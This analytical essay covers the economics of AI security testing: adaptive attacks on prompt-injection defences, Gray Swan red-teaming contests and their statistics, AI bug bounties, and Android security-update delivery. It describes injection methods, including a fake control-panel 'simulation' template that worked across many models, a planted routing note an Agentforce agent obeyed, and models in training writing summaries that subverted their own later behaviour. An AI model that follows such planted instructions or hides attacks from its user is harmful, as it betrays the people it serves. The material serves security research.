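How well a defence works depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. By refining their attacks in response to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, according to VentureBeat. They also ran a contest for human attackers, with a $200 prize on each challenge for the shortest prompt that worked.

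The tests also have to match the product. Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 included cases in which a safety filter passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had been much easier to hijack in July, so testing Fable alone could have made the product look safer than it was.

Anthropic has clear commercial reasons to publish these numbers. It cited its progress in November 2025 when it opened the Chrome extension to all Max subscribers. In July 2026 it published competitors' scores beside its own, using a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped build this benchmark, but it tested its own models without added safeguards and tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

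The competition could also lead labs to neglect other failures. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 at least matched Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users least often when working as an agent without production safeguards. Unlike injections, which usually hurt the customer, these requests usually hurt somebody else. One model is weak evidence of a pattern, though, and Opus 5 had improved on its predecessor at both resisting injections and refusing malicious computer-use tasks.

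### From one attempt to a hundred

As with jailbreaks, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A buyer who compares one lab's single-attempt rate with another's hundred-attempt rate could easily choose the worse product.

Repeated attacks on an AI agent are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, so repeating a failed attack often achieved little.

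The July computer-use test is an extreme example. About 15 of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Each of the 14 scenarios was attacked 200 times, so the success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others. The overall average of 0.54% doesn't describe either case well.

An attacker can also target many people at once instead of repeatedly attacking one. Anthropic points out that one instruction planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents visit the page and 1% follow the instruction, the attacker hijacks 100 of them without knowing who their users are.

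### Contests with cash prizes

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete to make AI agents misbehave. It held one with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people took part. They attacked 22 anonymous models and tried to produce 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, which the organisers released as targets in four waves. Participants either talked directly to the agent or planted instructions in other material the agent read.

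Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and paid out $171,800 in prizes, or $2.77 per successful attack. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average success rate of 12.7%, presumably calculated on a different base. Participants broke every model at least once in every category.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later contest that dealt only with planted instructions. Participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged whether the final answer hid the attack.

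The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8%) than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Real attackers normally know less about their target, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models, to make the comparison fairer to models without it.

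The contest showed that many models share some weaknesses. Attackers used one template, which included a fake control panel, to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Testing the best-defended model may therefore also reveal weaknesses in the others.

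### Who pays and who sets the targets

The labs whose models are attacked help fund and design these contests. The UK AI Security Institute and several labs sponsored the contest on planted instructions, which had $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the institute and with labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Each partner lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

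This arrangement gives the labs some control over what counts as a failure. But it doesn't guarantee them a good result, since Amazon's Nova models were among the more vulnerable when the researchers reran successful attacks. The labs also know which tasks their customers give to agents, so they can make the scenarios realistic. The greater risk is that labs agreeing on scenarios of shared interest will leave out any that matter to none of them. The published scenarios cover shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software, and much of this is work that businesses might pay an agent to do.

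According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), the company ran its own contest partly to teach people about prompt injection attacks. One prize-winning team tried writing its attacks in other languages.

Gray Swan relaunched its platform on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2. Participants attack the versions of agents that companies sell, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection both helped fund the contest and entered its own model, Beam.

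More prize money may not bring in a wider range of testers. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people can now do it. The company has added training and easier challenges for beginners. It also runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without their safeguards. Participants in these contests are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements.

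### Attacks outside the contests

Real injections are much harder to count than contest entries. Dziemian and colleagues cite six works showing that injections succeed against products in use, but don't say how many victims there were. The security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among risks to AI applications in 2025, for the second year running. VentureBeat says the ranking reflects incidents in real products, but the ranking doesn't show how many incidents there were or how much anyone lost.

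Threat reports don't fill this gap. None of the seven areas in Anthropic's September report covers the hijacking of other people's agents. Someone who plants text on a website doesn't need an account with the lab, so investigators can't find that person by looking for suspicious accounts. They would have to notice that an honest customer's agent had done something the customer didn't want. The attacker may also hide a successful attack from the customer, as the contest required. The small number of public cases is therefore poor evidence that attacks are rare.

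Some injections come from the agent itself. When an agent runs out of room for text, it summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that OpenAI caught some models in training writing summaries that subverted their own later behaviour. A test that plants hostile text only in web pages and emails would miss these injections.

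It isn't clear whether real attackers mostly target the labs' own products or tools made by other companies. One test suggests that other companies' tools deserve more attention. The security vendor Reco planted a fake routing note in a customer record that an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform would read. The agent ran on Anthropic's Fable and was explicitly told to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. It followed the note anyway and looked up deals with an unrelated company. Reco has an interest in finding such failures, and nobody lost anything in this one.

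Anthropic's zero out of 129 applies to its own product, Claude Cowork, with auto mode on. A company that builds an agent on the same model may not have equivalent filters, and it connects the agent to records and tools that Anthropic has never seen. If that agent leaks data, the customer may blame the company that built it before Anthropic. Anthropic then bears a smaller share of the loss than it would for a failure in its own browser extension, so it has less commercial reason to test agents that other companies build. The company that built the agent has a strong reason to test it, but probably has a much smaller red team than Anthropic.

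## Bug bounties and what labs pay outsiders to look for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Their published payouts and exclusions are a rough guide to what they most want found. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its payouts for security flaws. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn up to $30,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

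The $100,000 maximum dates from March 2025, when ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that OpenAI was raising it from $20,000. The latest increase mostly benefits people who find less spectacular flaws. For a medium, high or critical flaw, the middle of OpenAI's price range is now, on average, over four times what it was before.

OpenAI also pays extra for well-documented reports and has a loyalty scheme with five tiers. It plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features. New features probably contain many undiscovered flaws, and a leak just after a launch would be embarrassing, so here the company and its users want the same thing. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic, by contrast, treats features released as a beta or research preview as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means a lower reward. It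 may not want to pay full price for flaws its own engineers are about to find, but customers are already using those features.

### Six programs

OpenAI runs two other bounties. One, launched in March, covers safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, writing for the news site Digit. The other is for universal jailbreaks in biology, and OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, after offering up to $15,000 in an earlier round. Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes its scope.

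| Program | Top reward | What it pays for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | Safety problems that aren't security flaws |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaks of hidden reasoning, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, rule-breaking answers with no demonstrable harm |
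| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biosafety challenge | Other subjects |
| Anthropic security, May 2026 | No price in the policy | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers |
| Anthropic universal jailbreaks, 2025 | $25,000 | Universal jailbreaks for the four kinds of weapon, on an unreleased system | Other subjects |
| Google AI products, October 2025 | $30,000 with bonuses | Security flaws and abuse | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment problems |

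None of the six has a standing reward for an ordinary jailbreak, such as one that gets help with a scam. Anthropic and Google still invite reports of such problems, Anthropic by email and Google through the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

The companies have given similar reasons for these exclusions. When OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, it said that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. SecurityWeek reported that Google doesn't think a bounty is the right way to deal with problems in a model's content. An engineer can correct a faulty permission check and close the report, but a jailbreak may have thousands of variants, and retraining a model to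 refuse one may leave the rest working.

A low reward can also mean that a flaw is too easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one kind of non-biological request. If a lab paid $1,000 for each one, someone working at that speed could earn $6,000 an hour, and the lab would soon be paying for weaknesses it already knew about. An outsider would need to know how many such jailbreaks the lab has already found itself before concluding that a missing reward shows indifference.

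Commercial interest shows more clearly in what OpenAI's safety bounty covers. OpenAI pays for ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, which rivals can use for distillation. Such a leak would mostly harm OpenAI. The program excludes jailbreaks that produce messages for defrauding pensioners, where the harm falls mainly on the pensioners. But it also pays for ways around account bans, and fixing those hinders fraudsters too.

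### A test that a stranger can pass

OpenAI's biology bounties show that a lab can pay for jailbreaks if it decides in advance what counts as success. In 2025, OpenAI set ten questions about chemical and biological safety for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that got them all answered with several jailbreaks. The reward for a single prompt was larger because a reusable jailbreak is more useful to an attacker. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the questions to five and kept the $25,000 reward.

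People must apply to join these bounties, giving their experience and affiliation, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. For GPT-5.5, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI has a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless. But secrecy means the public may never learn whether anyone won, and other labs can't check whether the same attack works on their models.

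OpenAI accepts a prompt injection that hijacks an agent only if the harmful behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. An engineer can usually confirm such an attack within minutes, because one that works half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row. An attack that works 1% of the time could take hundreds of tries to confirm. Its finder would earn nothing under this rule, even though the attack could hijack many agents from a busy web page.

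### How researchers choose a target

The largest bug bounty may not attract the most work, because professional bug hunters have to weigh the size of a reward against their chance of earning it and the time it will take. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher has a 2% chance of finding a $30,000 flaw in 40 hours of work. The expected reward is $600, or $15 an hour. If the same researcher could instead spend five hours on a simpler feature with a 60% chance of earning $500, the expected reward would be $300, or $60 an hour.

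Looking for the $30,000 flaw is also a risky way to earn a living. In 50 attempts, or about a year of full-time work, the researcher would find one on average, but would have about a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of finding none. To match the $60 an hour from the simpler feature, the company would have to raise the reward to $120,000 or make the flaw four times as easy to find, for example by giving researchers documentation and test accounts.

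Competition reduces the expected reward further. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will report the simple bug first, looking for it is worth an expected $30 an hour instead of $60. This gives researchers a reason to look where few others have.

Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, found that researchers tend to move to newly launched programs, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. OpenAI's bonus pools for new features add to this incentive and could draw researchers away from an older product that still has many users, even if its remaining flaws are just as harmful.

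Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found that the number of valid reports rises only slightly as rewards increase. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each of 100 valid reports a year, then doubles the reward and gets 110. Its annual bill rises from $100,000 to $220,000, so the ten extra reports cost $12,000 each. The higher reward could still be worthwhile if it attracted better researchers or persuaded researchers to look for more serious flaws.

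Bounties can still be good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) concluded that the bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers both compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. The company pays only for results, so people who search and find nothing are not paid for their time.

A company's total payouts are sometimes more informative than its top reward. By October 2025, Google had paid outsiders more than $430,000 over about two years for finding flaws in its AI products. Across all its bounties, it paid more than $17 million in 2025 alone. Google may have had fewer AI products to test, but the narrow scope of its AI bounty probably also kept the total down.

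### A thousand reports

AI has made reports much cheaper to write, and the people who receive them still have to check whether they are true. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a simple formula for the cost of a genuine finding:

cost per genuine finding = (generation + validation) / (reports × share genuine).

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports at $2 each, and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. The total cost is $102,000. If 5% of the reports are genuine, each of the 50 real flaws costs $2,040 to find. If only 1% are genuine, each costs $10,200. Halving the price of writing a report would save just $20 per real flaw at the 5% rate, far less than making the reports more accurate would save.

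The company also pays far more than the sender. Suppose someone sends 1,000 reports, of which 1% are genuine and earn $500 each. The sender spends $2,000 and earns $5,000, for a profit of $3,000. The company pays the $5,000 in rewards and another $100,000 to have its engineers read everything. Sending low-quality reports in bulk can therefore be profitable for the sender even when it costs the two sides together far more than it is worth.

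A company can shift some of this cost back to the sender by requiring a working proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real. If testing cost the sender $50 per report, writing and testing all 1,000 would cost $52,000 and still earn only $5,000. At a reward of $500, the sender would need at least 10.4% of the reports to be genuine to break even. People who use AI carefully could still make money. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with every submission and closes AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

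Even careful bug reporters create work for the recipient. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as highly severe. It therefore had to read about five reports for every vulnerability it accepted, although some of the other reports may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

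Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They don't know what Mozilla actually spent, but their calculation shows that checking can easily cost as much as running the model. In a separate search with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs and got several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48, the runs cost at most about $417 to $833 per finding, not including the cost of checking the results.

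The sender can also filter the reports before passing them on. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the projects received fewer than one report for every twenty raw findings. This filtering matters most for volunteers, who have no budget for checking reports and may have to do it in their evenings.

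### GitHub and Google cut back

GitHub changed its bug bounty twice in 2026. In May it asked researchers for a working proof of concept and told them to focus on depth instead of volume. It also stopped paying cash for valid reports of low-risk bugs and began sending branded merchandise instead, according to the news aggregator daily.dev.

In July, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public program and an invitation-only one. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) connects the change to the growing number of AI-written submissions. Public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. The public reward for a critical flaw dropped from between $20,000 and $30,000 to a flat $10,000 (Krčmář, *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*). Researchers in the private program receive $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for medium, $20,000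 for high and at least $30,000 for critical. GitHub (2026) also promises them faster replies and closer contact with its engineers.

For the 40-hour search with a 2% chance of success, the expected reward would be $15 an hour for a member of the private program and $5 for everyone else. GitHub has a sensible reason to pay members more, since a researcher's record helps predict whether their next report will be worth reading. But newcomers have to build that record at the lower rate. A new tester often finds important bugs that the previous one missed, so GitHub may lose some unusual findings along with the bad reports.

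Google went further with its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language and Angular, a toolkit for building websites. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google had warned in March about a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

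Google may still accept reports through another bounty if they concern certain repositories that affect its cloud products. This exception keeps some protection for paying cloud customers, but people who use the free software elsewhere lose a route for paid reports. Google also directs researchers to a program that pays for security improvements, which it can use more easily than unverified warnings. It promises an update on the pause in early 2027. The volume of bad reports is a good reason for the pause, but commercial interest may have influenced which reports Google continued to accept.

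The same pressure didn't lower rewards everywhere. Google cut its rewards for Chrome in May, then partly reversed the cuts in October. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that the company quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption flaws to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact ones. OpenAI raised its rewards a few weeks later. Companies seem to be shifting their rewards from suspected flaws to proven ones, as Pesoli and colleagues predict.

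### What attackers pay

Some buyers want flaws kept secret so they can use them. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones and up to $5 million for Android phones. It offered up to $3 million for Chrome, which is 150 times Google's new top reward.

These are prices for different things. The broker wants exclusive access to a tool that works reliably against a fully protected device. Building one may mean combining several flaws and spending months getting around other defences. A bounty usually buys a report of a flaw with enough evidence for an engineer to fix it. Pesoli and colleagues mention an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude browser exploits. These worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed, so their cost of about $2,000 each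 isn't comparable with the $3 million.

Companies can't realistically outbid such brokers. Google's entire bounty spending for 2025 would have paid for only five or six reports at $3 million each. But bounties offer researchers a legal buyer and spare them from wondering who will use their work. The two markets can also affect each other, since a broker's customers can't use a flaw that a company has fixed.

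Most intruders don't need a multimillion-dollar tool. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers first got in through stolen or misused credentials in 22% of breaches, a software flaw in 20%, and phishing in 16%. Anthropic's bounty excludes phishing, account takeovers and compromises involving an insider. The exclusion is reasonable, since it would be a bad idea to let thousands of strangers try to deceive employees, but it means bounty hunters won't test some of the routes that attackers use most.

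A company can hire professionals to test those routes under supervision. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would work alongside OpenAI's own staff, using its models to challenge its defences. A company can give hired teams access and instructions that no company would offer to the public. It can also keep them quiet more easily, and it chooses what they attack.

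Bounties don't always draw people away from crime. An extortionist described in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected bounties from two of the victims.

### Paying for wider harms

Researchers have long proposed bounties for harms such as bias, and Twitter tried the idea in 2021 with a contest to demonstrate bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The winning entry altered artificial faces and showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. The judges could compare the algorithm's scores for two versions of the same face without having to settle every question about fairness.

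An AI lab could offer similar rewards for finding, for example, unsafe medical answers in Hausa or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to depend on it. The main objection is that these harms are hard to verify. A security engineer can check whether a stranger can read a private file, but two clinicians may disagree about whether an answer was harmful, as some did when rating ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Payment of a bounty would depend on how such a disagreement was resolved.

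Harmful answers are also easy to collect. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of questions, someone who uses software to ask 10,000 questions will get about 100 harmful answers and could submit each as a separate discovery. The lab already knows that its model sometimes fails, but it needs to find out which kinds of question cause unusually many failures.

One solution would be to pay for a pattern of failures instead of a single bad answer. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when people ask in Hausa about combining malaria medicines. The lab could ask other Hausa speakers to write 50 new questions of this kind, and pay the pharmacist if at least ten of the answers were dangerous. The report would pass about 96% of the time if the true failure rate were 30%, but far less than 1% of the time if it were 5%, however carefully the pharmacist had chosen the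 original examples.

This check would cost more than running a proof of concept. If writing the questions and judging the answers took 15 hours at $40 an hour, each report would cost $600 to check, and checking large numbers of AI-written reports would quickly become unaffordable. The lab could limit the number of reports per person, or ask for a small set of results before beginning the full test. It would also have to pay for checks in languages that bring in little revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to leave those languages out.

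Some harms are much harder to verify than others. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a bounty is probably a poor way to find it. Sycophancy is easier to verify, because a tester can show the chatbot agreeing with both sides of the same quarrel. For fraud, a lab could copy the design of the biology bounty and set five requests that its model should always refuse. That bounty might achieve little, though, because scammers can often use requests that look harmless instead.

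Grok's sexualised edits of photos of real people would have been among the easiest harms to verify, because a tester could have submitted a volunteer's photograph with a plain request. xAI would only have had to decide beforehand that such edits were a failure worth paying to find.

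## Who gets security fixes for phones, old software and old models

A bug report protects people only after the company has fixed the flaw and the fix has reached their devices. For more than a decade, researchers have measured how often this happens on Android phones, so phones are good evidence of how companies treat products that no longer earn them much. Outsiders know far less about what AI labs do for their older models.

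### How a fix reaches an Android phone

Google publishes a bulletin of Android fixes every month. Chip makers add fixes for their own software when needed. The phone maker works out which of its phones have the flaws, adapts the fixes to its own version of Android and tests the result. A mobile carrier often tests the update again before releasing it, and then the owner has to install it.

A phone's owner gets most of the protection from a security fix but controls only the last step, installing it. Google benefits when people trust Android, and carriers collect monthly payments from customers whose phones work. The chip maker and the phone maker have usually been paid in full by the time a fix is needed. The phone maker still has a reputation to protect, but it may also sell a new phone sooner if the old one stops getting updates.

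Updates also cost a lot to prepare. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Samsung would need about 20,000 variations of each update to cover every combination of model, country and carrier.

*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) followed updates for 274 models on the four largest US carriers from August 2015 to December 2019. Half of the updates came out more than 24 days after Google's bulletin, and phones typically took another 11 days to install them. The 11-day figure is probably too high, because the researchers saw a phone only when its owner logged in to a particular social network, about every six days. But attackers don't need much time, since most exploits for a published flaw appear within two weeks.

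The average phone model received only about 35% of the monthly bulletins. Each update includes the earlier fixes, so skipping a bulletin delays its fixes until the next update. Suppose a phone gets every third bulletin, 24 days after Google publishes it. Fixes from that bulletin arrive after 24 days, while fixes from the two skipped bulletins arrive after about 54 and 84 days. The average delay is then about 54 days, more than twice the delay for the bulletins that the maker didn't skip.

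Delays at the chip maker are harder to see. Phone makers' bulletins leave out chip flaws they haven't fixed, according to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), so no single source shows how long each phone stayed exposed.

### Newer, dearer and more popular phones

In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight manufacturers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they decide which devices to patch. Its 2018 report found that all eight concentrated support on newer products, and that several favoured more expensive and more popular ones, as Phan notes in *FTC Releases "Best Practices" to Improve Mobile Device Security*. The manufacturers also considered the severity of the flaw, the cost of support and their partners' wishes, according to Orrick's *FTC's Report on Mobile-Device-Security-Update Practices* (2018).

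Some of these criteria serve the public as well as the company. A fix for a popular phone protects more people, and severe flaws should be fixed first. Price is harder to defend as a criterion, because someone with a cheap phone may do all their banking on it. Price also doesn't fully explain the differences in support, which the FTC found varied widely even among devices that cost the same. The FTC also found that some devices never got an update.

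Manufacturers that controlled their own operating systems tended to promise longer support. WSGR Data Advisor explains that they had less customisation to do, which made each update cheaper. Many of the companies didn't keep regular records of their update decisions, so some may not have known which customers they were neglecting. In 2017 only 7% of devices with Google's app store ran a version of Android with up-to-date security patches, according to Reed Smith (2018).

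Phone buyers had no way of telling which manufacturers were careless about security, so they couldn't punish the careless ones by shopping elsewhere. Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, compare this to a used-car market in which only the seller knows which cars are bad. They collected data from 20,400 Android devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical flaws, excluding devices whose status was unclear. The average device got 1.26 updates a year. The researchers didn't measure how many of the exposed devices were attacked.

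A study of Android updates found that manufacturers caused most of the delay. After a new version first appeared on a given model, half of the phones of that model had it within 30 days, but the average Android version took 350 days to reach half of all devices. If owners had been the main obstacle, updates would have spread slowly within each model too.

To help buyers, Thomas and colleagues gave each manufacturer a score out of ten:

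score = 4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

Here f is the proportion of devices free from critical flaws over time, u is the proportion running the newest version that the manufacturer has shipped on any device, and m is the average number of known flaws that the manufacturer hasn't fixed on any device. LG, the best manufacturer with enough data, had f = 0.22, u = 0.33 and m = 0.62. Its score was 0.88 + 0.99 + 2.10, or 3.97. Walton scored 0.27. Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, scored 5.17. With a public score like this, a manufacturer that neglected updates could lose sales and so bear a larger share of the harm.

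Jones and colleagues found that phones received far fewer updates once the model was about three years old, but the updates they did get arrived as quickly as those for newer models. Companies therefore seem to neglect old phones mainly by not preparing updates for them. They also found that updates fixing severe flaws generally came out no faster than the rest.

Update delays sometimes depended heavily on the carrier. Updates reached Motorola phones after a median of 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. But Acar and colleagues found that carriers had little influence. Among Samsung phones on monthly support, updates took an average of 29 days to reach those sold under a carrier's brand and 26 days to reach the others. Both results could be right, since an average across 109 carriers can hide large differences between them.

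### The same phone in different countries

Acar and colleagues studied 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, using update records from 2014 to 2023. Google's Pixel phones had the best record, with an update every month. One of the researchers works for Google, but the update records are public.

Samsung assigns each device an update schedule, and many devices move to a slower one as they age. While on the monthly schedule, a device received 33 updates on average, about 25 days after each bulletin. On the twice-yearly schedule, it received four on average, about 62 days after the bulletin. No Samsung tablet was ever on the monthly schedule.

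Updates also varied widely between countries, even among devices on monthly support. The table shows three of the five countries with the most updates and two of the five with the fewest.

| Country | Updates received | Length of monthly support, days | Delay after the bulletin, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 39 | 1,068 | 21 |
| Uzbekistan | 38 | 1,043 | 18 |
| India | 37.5 | 1,050 | 19.5 |
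| Ecuador | 16 | 929 | 51 |
| Jamaica | 15 | 903 | 52 |

Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because India and Uzbekistan did as well as Luxembourg. Market size might explain India's good result, but not Uzbekistan's. The five worst-served countries were all in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the cause may have been a regional office or local carriers.

Companies also neglect expensive products. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 was on the company's list for monthly updates, but four versions for US carriers went almost ten months without one. Acar and colleagues matched 142 known flaws, six of them critical, to these versions. Samsung had a strong commercial reason to look after people who had bought a folding phone, so the gap looks more like a mistake than a policy.

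After support ended, an unpatched device accumulated an average of 76 known flaws within three months and 382 within two years, about 50 of them critical. Attackers could exploit roughly 89% of the flaws without the owner doing anything, and 27% over a network. The researchers matched flaws to devices by Android version and chip, so the counts may include flaws that a particular phone didn't have.

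### Five years, if the maker provides updates

The European Union has tried to lengthen support by law. Since June 20, 2025, its ecodesign rules have covered operating system updates for at least five years after a manufacturer stops selling a model, according to the European Commission's *Smartphones and Tablets*. But the legal text says manufacturers must make updates available free "if they provide" them.

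Motorola's lawyers take this to mean that the company doesn't have to produce any updates. Malte Kramme, a law professor in Hannover, told heise online's *5 years of updates* that the wording was poor but that legislators can't have meant to pass a rule that regulates nothing. Android Authority's *Motorola is getting away with zero OS updates thanks to regulatory loophole* (2026) reports that Finland's authorities side with Motorola. The European Commission's *Do Android update requirements cover only minor versions* leans towards the stricter reading, because the rule is meant to stop phones from becoming obsolete too early. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and the Commission must review the regulation by September 2027.

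Motorola's Moto G17 shows how hard it still is for buyers to find out how long a phone will get security updates. Heise online says Motorola promised only two or three years of them for the G17 and two similar phones, while Android Authority says the G17 gets five. Both say it won't get new versions of Android. Shukla (2026) explains in *Here's How Long Every 2026 Motorola Phone Will Get Software Updates* that Motorola usually decides on support phone by phone. It promises seven years for its expensive Signature model.

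Other companies now provide security fixes for much longer than they used to. Google and Samsung promise seven years for their best phones, and Samsung promises six for some of its cheapest. Manufacturers now advertise long support, so competition may have done as much as the law to extend it.

Some phones sold in Britain, which is outside the EU, still have very short support periods. On November 30, 2026, Motorola's UK website was selling the moto e15 for £69.98 with security updates only until December, according to KBY Technologies' *Phone Security Updates* (2026). A flagship phone from Motorola, Samsung or Google bought that day had support until 2033.

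A second European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets a clearer duty for products with digital elements. Manufacturers will generally have to handle security flaws for at least five years, and longer if people can reasonably be expected to keep using the product. Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's guidance that five years is "a floor, not a default". The rules take full effect in December 2027. Products already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

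The reporting duty came sooner, on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Addleshaw Goddard points out that this duty continues after support ends, when manufacturers no longer have a duty to handle flaws. A company could therefore have to report attacks on an old phone to the authorities without having to fix the flaw.

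### What makes a vendor hurry

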